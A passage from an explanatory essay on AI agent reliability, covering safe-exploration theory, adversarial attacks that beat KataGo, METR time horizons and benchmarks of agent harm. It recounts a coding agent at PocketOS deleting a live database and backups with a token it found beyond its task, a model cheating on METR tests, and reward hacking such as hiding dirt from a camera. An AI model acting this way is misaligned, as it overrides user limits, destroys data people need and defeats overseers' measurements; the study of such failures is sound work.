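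If L is 0.001 per second, copying an example from up to 1 second away adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk of an accident, so twenty such mistakes would add at most two points. With a limit of 0.1 seconds, twenty mistakes would add at most 0.2 points, but the robot would need many more examples. To cover gaps from 0 to 20 seconds, it might need about 20 examples of each action with the wider limit and 200 with the narrower one. If it also had to account for the car's speed, the rain, the light and its own load, with 20 levels of each, it would have 3.2 million combinations to cover.

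### When an action changes what comes next

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor in the same sequence of situations, so it doesn't count an error that does no immediate harm but leads somewhere worse, such as safely crossing a road into a dead end. Plaut and colleagues' 2025 paper instead compares two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the agent and one by the mentor. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of T − 1.

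They prove that, under similar assumptions, an agent can keep both its regret and its number of questions growing more slowly than T, even in an unknown environment with traps, endless new states and no resets. The key step is the inequality

regret over T steps ≤ (T + 1) × total extra risk

where the total extra risk is the kind that asking for help brings down to zero. If the agent has a 0.1% chance of ending up somewhere worse than the mentor would, it can lose about 0.1% of the possible reward, or 1,000 points over a million steps.

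However, the agent must ask its mentor many questions. Over T steps, with n measurements per situation, the number of questions grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions with one measurement, 530,000 with ten and 930,000 with a hundred. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a set of the mentor's past decisions could reduce the number considerably.

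These agents ignore rewards and try only to do as well as the mentor. According to the same paper, Kosoy designed an agent in 2019 that can do better than its mentor and eventually approach the best possible reward. The mentor must take only safe actions and must sometimes take the best one. The numbers of states and of hypotheses about the world must also be finite.

### Doing nothing when nobody can help

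A mentor may be unavailable or too slow. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that can either use an existing policy or do nothing. Doing nothing always gives a reward of 0, while using the policy gives at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well in one familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that situation.

Liaw and Plaut show that caution is necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that uses its policy on the first step regardless of the situation can have an infinite expected loss. They also show that caution is not always enough. If every situation is far from the familiar one, the agent cannot find out whether its policy works without risking a disaster, so no algorithm can guarantee that average regret falls to zero.

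The algorithm trusts only a region around the familiar situation and does nothing outside it. It divides the region into small cells and uses the policy in each one until the results show that it does harm there. For a task of T steps, the region has a radius of ln T, which is about 14 for a million steps. If L is 1, the agent can lose about 14 points on one attempt, which it can make up over a million steps. For any fixed distribution of situations, its average regret falls to zero, though slowly if there are many measurements or if unfamiliar situations are common.

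This agent learns from its own mistakes, as long as they are not disastrous, whereas the agents in Plaut and colleagues' 2024 and 2025 papers learn only from the mentor's answers. But it needs a safe way to do nothing, and a car on a motorway or a surgeon halfway through an operation may not have one. Its designers must also know L. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable in an absolute sense, because a long enough task could make up for any loss. An agent in a real trap could not make up for its loss however long the task lasted.

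### Can a language-model agent tell what is familiar?

The algorithms that ask for help or do nothing need a measure of distance that reflects danger. Developers can convert any text into a list of numbers and measure the distance between two lists, but similar texts can have very different consequences. On a Linux computer, the command `rm -r build/*` empties one folder, but with a space before the slash, it tries to delete the folder and everything else on the computer.

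Suppose a measure puts these two commands 0.01 apart, but the chance of disaster is almost 0 for one and almost 1 for the other. Then L must be about 100. To keep the extra risk from each mistake below 0.01%, the agent could copy the mentor's earlier action only when the distance was less than one millionth, so it would ask the mentor almost every time.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues gives a similar example. If the risk of cancer jumped once a spot on an X-ray was larger than 3 mm, a good measure of distance would have to treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as very different. The agent doesn't need to know how the measure works, only how far it is from the nearest relevant example. But the proof requires these distances to be exactly right, which the researchers compare to detecting unfamiliar inputs perfectly, a problem that remains unsolved.

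A better measure for a language-model agent would compare the effects of its actions, such as which files they delete and whether anyone has a copy. The agent would then have to predict those effects, sometimes without seeing the backups, but the proof assumes that it observes everything relevant. Developers could test a proposed measure on pairs of situations it rates as close, checking whether the mentor's choice in one would be dangerous in the other. Rare dangerous cases would be the hardest to find and could matter most.

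For some dangers, a simple rule may work better than any measure of similarity. For example, deployed agents have deleted data that people needed. A developer can require approval for every permanent deletion, however familiar it looks. Such a rule protects only against dangers the developer has thought of.

### Can a mentor judge a strategy nobody has tried?

In most of these methods, the mentor chooses an action and doesn't have to evaluate the agent's plan. A surgeon can show what they would do next without understanding every alternative. This makes the mentor's job easier, but it also favours familiar strategies. If AlphaGo had asked a professional to choose its 37th move against Lee Sedol, the professional would probably have chosen a conventional one.

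The agent could instead propose a move and ask the mentor whether it is safe. Cohen and colleagues think that blocking dangerous actions is better than their own method if the mentor can recognise them in time. But Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never carry it out. A person might approve each of 100 harmless-looking steps without seeing where they lead. A mentor who rejected everything unfamiliar would prevent such disasters, but would also reject many discoveries.

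The methods that use a mentor make this trade-off differently. Mentee acts on its own predictions once it has little left to learn from its mentor, so it can follow a plan that the mentor would never think of, but nothing guarantees that the plan is safe. The pessimistic agent needs every model on its list to predict a good enough result from a plan, which becomes less likely as the plan departs further from experience. Plaut and colleagues' agents learn to imitate the mentor, so they have no reason to look for better strategies.

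A mentor may be able to judge how much harm a test could do even when they can't judge the strategy itself. A chemist who doesn't know whether a new reaction will work can still approve a trial with one gram behind a safety screen, if they can put a limit on the possible damage. Cohen and colleagues make a similar comparison with parents, who try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that a mistake might break an arm but not a neck. This lets an agent discover things its mentor couldn't have predicted, as long as the mentor is right about the worst that could happen. The mentor may have good grounds for setting that limit for a new chemical, but a small trial of a new computer virus could grow because the virus can copy itself.

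## Do superhuman game players still blunder?

Even a superhuman Go program can blunder, which suggests that practice alone does not rid an agent of serious errors. Unlike the agents in the last section, a Go program can repeat a mistake as often as it needs to learn from it. KataGo, the strongest one that anyone can download, learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. Yet researchers have found a trap that beats it almost every time, and people can learn to set it without a computer's help.

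### Training a program to beat one opponent

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. Like any player, it could only place stones or pass. It learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. AlphaZero's search uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves, but the adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could run that network on any position but could not see its weights.

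A new program that loses every game learns little, so the adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo. It moved on to a stronger version whenever it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the latest network playing without search, the researchers increased KataGo's search in stages, up to 131,072 simulations per move.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It left a few weak stones scattered in KataGo's territory. KataGo treated them as dead and passed, but under the rules in use, territory with enemy stones in it scored nothing. Playing without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of these games. After its last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. The researchers fixed this by forbidding KataGo to pass early. They then trained a second adversary, which found a more serious weakness.

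### The ring

In Go, neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The second adversary first places a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the researchers call a cyclic group. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it usually doesn't, and it loses all the stones in the ring at once.

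In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The adversary began the small group at move 20 and started to surround the ring at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring at any point before move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often one move before the capture.

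| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is better than any human player once it runs more than about 128 simulations per move, so it was far above that level in the last three rows. The adversary ran only 600 simulations per move. Its training took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

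### A beginner that beats the champion

The adversary plays Go at a novice's level, with a rank of about 17 kyu after more than 2,300 games on a public server. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. So a novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, who beat novices. Elo ratings can't represent this circle because they give each player a single number.

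Without further training, the adversary also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

People can use the trap against other programs more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur who was the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then set the trap without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo-based bot unaffiliated with the researchers. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the trap against several more programs.

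### Why self-play leaves the gap

David Wu, who created KataGo, gives a likely cause in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later research on the attack. Large groups can fight each other in an enormous number of ways. The network learns ordinary fights because they come up often enough in self-play, but rings are rare, and what it learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well to them.

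KataGo's training included about 57 million self-play games. If a ring decided one in a million of them (an invented figure), only about 57 games would have taught the network anything about capturing rings.

Self-play may also keep such positions rare. If both copies of the program rate a ring as safe, neither attacks or defends it. The ring then survives, so the result of the game doesn't correct the network's evaluation. Random noise in the priors can make a program try one odd move, but this trap can take more than 100 moves, many of which look bad by ordinary standards.

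Wang and colleagues also showed that the ring itself misleads the network. They changed the colour of one stone in a position, which broke the ring but did not change the winner or the best next moves. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

### Why more search helps only partly

Search replaces the network's evaluation of the current position with its evaluations of later ones. This works if the later evaluations are more accurate. If the network rates the ring as safe until the move before the capture, the search has to reach almost as far as the capture to detect the danger.

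A stronger adversary can delay the capture by more moves. In a sample of 25 games that the adversary won against KataGo with a modest search budget, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. In 25 wins against KataGo with 10 million simulations, the average was 8.4 moves. If a search had to consider five options at every turn, looking two moves further ahead would take 25 times as much work.

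Extra search fixes many individual blunders. The researchers tested ten positions in which KataGo had chosen a losing move with 1,600 simulations. With 500,000, it chose a winning move in eight. They also tested five positions from games KataGo had lost with a million simulations. With a billion, it still chose a losing move in all five. Because these five positions came only from lost games, they don't show how often a billion simulations would fail. Even 10 million simulations take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

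### Three defences

A fair test of a defence uses an attacker trained against it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences this way in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

KataGo already had the first defense. Since December 2022, Wu had started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the trap was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a new version of KataGo that ran only 32 simulations per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same version running 4,096 simulations per move. Tseng and colleagues then beat two later versions.

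One of their attackers found a flaw unrelated to rings. KataGo gave away two stones in a position where it would need to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions made the recapture illegal. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions did not change with the version of the rule. He suspects that the network ignores the rule because the rule almost never matters.

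The second defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo partly against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 simulations, but the next adversary usually found a way to beat it. The defence also seems to have weakened KataGo somewhat in ordinary play. At 4,096 simulations each, the original version beat the final one in 66% of games.

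The third defence was a different type of network. The programs known to fall for the trap probably all used convolutional networks, which analyse small areas of the board and combine the results, and so might misjudge a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, rates the program just short of superhuman when it runs 32,768 simulations.

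The table shows how new attackers did against each defence. The last column gives the computing power used to train the attacker as a share of that used to train the defender. All the attackers used the ring except the one marked "gift".

| Defence | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 (gift) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
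| Attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, last adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, last adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, separate adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds, separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
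| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The defences made attacks harder. At 4,096 simulations, the original adversary had won 97% of games against the undefended KataGo, but the separate adversary, which had never faced the intermediate versions, won almost none against the defended one. The last row shows that convolutional networks aren't the whole cause of the vulnerability. It doesn't show that attacks need little training, because the attacker had far more training than the defender, although most of it was done earlier, against KataGo.

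Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a known attack takes little computing power, but defending against the next variation is hard, even though the variations look like the same trick to a person. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. The researchers therefore suggest looking for ways to generate attacks with less computing power, so that a program can train against many more of them.

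### Newer defences

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They ran 720 games against the original adversary, starting from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The adversary's success rate was 70% against an ordinary convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one.

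This test was easier than those of Tseng and colleagues because the adversary had no chance to adapt to the new network. Both networks had learned from a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. The ordinary network still did poorly, which suggests that the underlying problem is a shortage of rings in the training data, and that self-play is only one possible cause of that shortage.

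The gap between ordinary strength and resistance to attack may not be unique to Go. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) tested programs for a card game. Programs that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The experiment used only one training run per defence, so some of that difference could be luck.

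KataGo's website lists a strong new network from March 2026, but nobody seems to have published a test of it against a newly trained attacker. No published defence has been shown to withstand such an attacker.

### Is KataGo really superhuman?

KataGo is still far ahead of people who play ordinary Go against it. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, but he had a two-stone handicap in his favour in each game. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* puts this advantage at about 18 points and reports that KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Shin had studied the program for months. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many experts would have considered even one win a success. Shin said before the match that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, according to International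 Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

The best human player needs a head start against KataGo, but an amateur who knows the trap could beat a bot based on an earlier version of KataGo even after giving it a nine-stone handicap. One interpretation is that these programs are superhuman only on average. Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which a program fails if an ordinary skilled player could take over at some point and reliably turn a loss into a win. KataGo fails because an amateur who took over would capture the small group inside the ring. It also isn't an efficient agent in Arbital's sense, since anyone who knows the trap can predict the mistake.

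On the other reading, the attack is weak evidence of how KataGo would do against ordinary opponents. The adversary needed unlimited use of KataGo's network and about a million games against opponents that did not learn from their losses. Many people had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without exploiting the weakness. A human champion who played a million games without remembering any of them would probably also show weaknesses.

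The trap was hard to find, as the second reading says, but it is not hard to use. Pelrine needed only a set of game records to use it, and had no access to the bot's network. A program's average win rate therefore predicts its results well against opponents who aren't looking for its weaknesses, but poorly once someone has a reason to look and can share what they find.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The programs they attacked also couldn't learn from their losses, because their networks stayed fixed between games. A person who lost a large ring once would probably watch for the next one. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it, but they didn't test any.

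## How reliable are agents in real work?

Unlike KataGo in those experiments, most deployed agents don't face a trained attacker, so an average success rate should be a more useful guide to how they will perform. The best-known measure of this kind for language-model agents is the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

### Measuring ability in hours

An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. "Length" means how long the task takes a human expert. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve of the form

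chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the t at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a task takes people, and agents usually finish several times faster when they succeed. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, they have clear instructions, and a computer can score them, so an agent with this horizon may not be able to do half of everything an employee does in two hours. The human times come from people who were new to the project, so someone familiar with it would often be faster.

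These are METR's values for three of Anthropic's models. The 80% value for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where the author and investor Ramez Naam reads it from METR's chart.

| Model | Date of estimate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min |
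| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 h | about 4 h |

In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so the first two rows are not its latest figures. METR also warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, and that the 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR couldn't produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated.

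METR released a harder set of tasks in November, with results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

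The growth rate seems more trustworthy than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

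### Why the 80% horizon is so short

Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. The simplest model of failure predicts a much smaller gap. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human minutes. This is like LeCun's argument about errors in a long answer, with minutes in place of words. The chance of success is then

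2^(−t/h)

so it halves with every additional h minutes. It equals 80% when t is 0.32 × h. For Opus 4.5, that would be about 93 minutes, more than three times the 27 minutes METR measured.

Ord has since given up the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds one more number, k:

2^(−(t/h)ᵏ)

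If k is 1, this is the old model. If k is below 1, the risk per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. This table applies those values to a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes.

| Failure rate | k | 80% horizon | Success on a task ten times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 93 min | 0.1% |
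| Typical AI agent | 0.6 | 44 min | 6% |
| People | 0.37 | 14 min | 20% |

A falling failure rate therefore explains much of the gap, but a time as short as 27 minutes would require a k of about 0.48. For this reason, Ord expected Opus 4.5 to have a lower k than other models. Hamilton's estimate of k for Opus 4.5 was about the same as for the others, which puzzled Ord. He suspects that there is too little data on any single model.

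The failure rate may fall because an agent is good at some tasks and hopeless at others, and mostly fails the hopeless ones early, rather than because it gets more careful as it works. METR's figures for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, support this explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a constant failure rate and six runs per task, it should have succeeded every time on at most about 6% of these tasks.

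A small share of tasks that an agent always fails can produce the gap between its 50% and 80% horizons. Suppose an agent failed 16% of tasks whatever their length, and had a constant chance of failing per minute of task length on the rest. If its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, its 80% horizon would be 27 minutes. The 16% is an assumption chosen to match the gap, and it would be wrong if the agent solved nearly all the shortest tasks. But the example shows that a short 80% horizon could come from a few kinds of task that the agent can't do, or from broken tasks that nobody could do, and trying again wouldn't help with either.

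The 80% horizon is also hard to measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for them than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 falls almost at the edge of the range where difficulty barely changes with task length, so a slight change in success rates could move it by many minutes.

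Many jobs need a success rate much higher than 80%. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each of ten separate tasks has only about an 11% chance of getting all ten right. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, the length of task an agent can get right 99 times in 100, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Nobody knows what that length is. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the existing data about equally well, but Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long.

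### From test tasks to office tasks

Agents appear less reliable in company records than in METR's tests. In November 2026, OpenAI published success rates for coding agents on research tasks its staff gave them. The Russian technology site iXBT reports the figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded without help 46% of the time, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

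The rate also depended heavily on the type of work:

| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of models | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

This fits the idea that agents have particular weaknesses, though some types of task may just be longer than others. OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the figures would understate the progress.

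Naam used OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google to estimate 80% horizons for real work. He got about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

Part of that gap comes from whose speed is used to measure task length. Naam notes that an expert in a field may finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the skilled newcomers METR timed. A week of work for a newcomer could then be half a day for an expert, and OpenAI's agents succeed at nearly half of such tasks. But the gap at 80% is more than tenfold, so the difference in speed can't explain all of it. Real requests are also vaguer than test questions, and nobody removes the bad ones beforehand. METR found that agents did worse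 on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of using an automatic score.

Two smaller tests had similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the daily work of the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. METR asked models to design tests for its own research. Faisal reports that METR's staff found none of the designs good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 came close. Neither result shows how often the models would succeed at other jobs, but both concern work that no computer can score.

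### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Like any average success rate, a time horizon doesn't distinguish deleting a project from any other failure. A deletion in METR's tests does no real harm, but in April 2026 an agent deleted a real company's data.

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, describes an accident involving Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that its login details didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

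To do this, the agent needed a token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed data to be deleted. The agent guessed, without checking, that the volume belonged only to the staging environment, but it held the live database. In nine seconds, one command erased the database and the backups that Railway kept on the same volume.

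When Crane asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying. It also quoted the instruction it had broken, which was not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless the user asked for them. So the rule was in the text the agent was working from, and the agent could apply it to its own action afterwards.

Several ordinary safeguards could have prevented the accident or limited the damage. With a narrower token, the command would have failed. Railway's interface could have required confirmation or blocked staging commands from affecting live data. A recent backup stored elsewhere would have let PocketOS recover the same day. Instead, as Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports, the company had to fall back on a three-month-old copy, and rental firms lost access to reservations and customer records they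 needed that weekend. Railway was later able to restore the missing data only because it had off-site backups that the agent couldn't reach.

Crane blamed Cursor for advertising protections that didn't work, and Railway for accepting such a command without a check and for keeping backups on the volume they were meant to protect. Those complaints seem fair. But PocketOS had also left a powerful token where an agent could read it and had no recent backup of its own, although Crane says the company didn't know how much the token allowed. Each of the three companies could have prevented the harm from the model's bad decision.

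*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) lists similar accidents involving Replit, Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Cowork, as well as Cursor. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) cites one from July 2025 in which a coding agent destroyed more than 1,200 records.

These reports show what can go wrong, but they don't give an error rate, because nobody has counted the sessions in which an agent had similar access and did no harm. They also don't compare agents with people, who delete live databases by mistake too. A company choosing between an agent and a contractor would need error rates for both, doing the same work with the same permissions.

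### How often do agents do damage?

Controlled tests can measure how often agents cause harm, because the researchers know how many times they ran the agent. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) measures "harmful success", in which a coding agent completes a harmless request but causes damage along the way. It uses separate automatic checks for task completion and for harm. The leading agents completed over 95.1% of tasks on average, but only 37.0% without causing harm. About three in five of the tasks they completed therefore involved damage that an ordinary test of task completion would have missed.

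The researchers built their tasks to bring out this particular failure, much as the adversary in Go steers KataGo towards a ring, so the three-in-five rate doesn't measure how often agents cause damage in ordinary work. They also tested agents that they hadn't used while building the benchmark, which makes it less likely that the tasks exploit the quirks of a few models. The result is still good evidence that the weakness is widespread.

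*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) is broader, with about 7,400 test cases based on real software projects. It tests whether agents overstep when they edit code, handle files or interact with the rest of the system, and finds that violations are common even in leading agents. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* focuses on vague instructions for running live systems, where a person would often ask what the user meant rather than assume. The danger at PocketOS came from this kind of unchecked assumption.

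*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) sorts operational failures of coding agents by type. It counts 134 cases of destructive operations and 105 in which the agent failed to retrieve the context it needed, and attributes both to agents acting on outdated or incomplete information about the project. For example, an agent might read a file, spend an hour on something else, and then overwrite changes a colleague made in the meantime. The paper recommends making agents reread a file before writing to it and requiring someone to confirm changes to critical files, neither of which depends on the agent recognising the danger.

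Developers also test their own models. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes testing whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in production, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement on one kind of overstepping, but OpenAI wrote the test after an accident and then used it to judge its own next model. A clean result also can't rule out rare violations, and an agent can do a lot of damage inside its authorised target, for example by deleting the wrong folder in a project it has permission to edit.

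These rates can't be averaged because each test counts something different. A company could get a more relevant number by running an agent on copies of its own systems and recording every deletion, overwrite and permission change, including those in tasks that succeeded.

### Does the agent learn from its error?

The agent at PocketOS admitted its mistake in writing, but the admission was only an answer about one transcript and did not change the model's weights. Unless someone saved the exchange, the next session would start with no record of it. A lesson can be carried into later sessions in three ways.

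The developer can change the model's weights by training it on the failure, which can help every user of the next version. But the developer first has to learn about the failure and turn it into a training example. Later training may also weaken what the model learned, as happened to the Pong agent that kept forgetting its danger zone.

The agent or its user can save a note that later sessions will read. This takes almost no effort and works immediately, but it helps only the people who share the note, and only if the agent reads it at the right moment. The lesson in the note must also be neither too narrow nor too broad. "Never delete volume 7" is too narrow to prevent the next accident, while "never delete anything" would stop the agent from clearing out old files. The agent in *Learn2Play Bench* that ruled out a whole class of gem combinations after one failure drew too broad a lesson.

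A person can also write a new instruction. This is the quickest remedy and the easiest to check, but PocketOS had already tried it. Instructions make an action less likely but don't prevent it. A second rule that explicitly forbade deleting volumes might have helped in that case, but it would not have stopped an agent that mistook real data for test data.

The evidence that agents avoid repeating mistakes comes mostly from their behavior within a single task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, attributes much of the growth in horizons to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. It also sorts failed runs from two models by cause. Repeating an action that didn't work accounted for more than a third of 31 failures by an older version of GPT-4, but only two of 32 by o1, a later model. The small models in *Feedback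 That Backfires*, which often preferred to repeat a failed call, are therefore probably a poor guide to how the strongest agents behave.

Adapting within a task doesn't help with a mistake like the one at PocketOS, because the first attempt does the damage. The agent would have to carry the lesson into a new session and recognise the danger at a different company with a different hosting service. *Learn2Play Bench* shows that agents can use records to improve from one attempt to the next, but it tests them in games where a bad attempt loses only points. A direct test would run an agent many times in a copy of the PocketOS system, with and without a note about the accident, and then repeat the test in a system where the same danger looks different.

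Changing what an agent can do doesn't require it to learn anything. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* tested a combination of written guidelines and purpose-built tools, which cut misbehaviour by up to 52% on average without hurting task performance. The paper concludes that agents need changes to the actions available to them as well as better advice. But about half or more of the misbehaviour remained. An access token that can't delete a database gives stronger protection, because it works even if the agent has forgotten the last accident, misread its notes or guessed wrong about which volume it is looking at.

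## What happens when the new strategy exploits a flaw in the reward?

The agent at PocketOS clearly failed, because it broke its instructions. But an agent can also earn more reward by doing something its designers would hate. Researchers call this reward hacking when the agent earns reward in a way the designers did not intend, without doing the task they meant. A search that finds a brilliant new strategy can also find a loophole, because both are unusual actions that score well and training responds only to the score.

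### Why a wider search can give a worse result

Suppose a cleaning robot earns up to 100 points for how clean the floor looks to a ceiling camera. Its software picks strategies at random, tests each one, and keeps the one with the highest score. One rare strategy works better than anything people do, and an even rarer one hides the dirt from the camera.

| Idea | How often the software picks it | Measured reward | True value |
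|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep the open floor | Nearly always | 60 | 60 |
| Move the chairs, then sweep | 1 in 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Use a sweeping pattern nobody has tried | 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 90 |
| Push the dirt under the rug | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10 |

The average result depends on how many ideas the software tests:

| Ideas tested | Measured reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68 | 68 |
| 100 | 81 | 80 |
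| 2,000 | 91 | 74 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10 |

The measured reward alone would mislead a designer into concluding that more search always helps. Testing only 100 ideas avoids the rug 99% of the time but finds the new pattern only about 10% of the time. Rejecting unusual ideas also tends to miss the new pattern, since it is unusual too.

A new strategy can exploit a flaw in the reward only if the reward differs from what the designers want. AlphaGo's designers wanted a program that wins at Go, and the reward measured exactly that, so a strange move that helped it win, like move 37, was a success.

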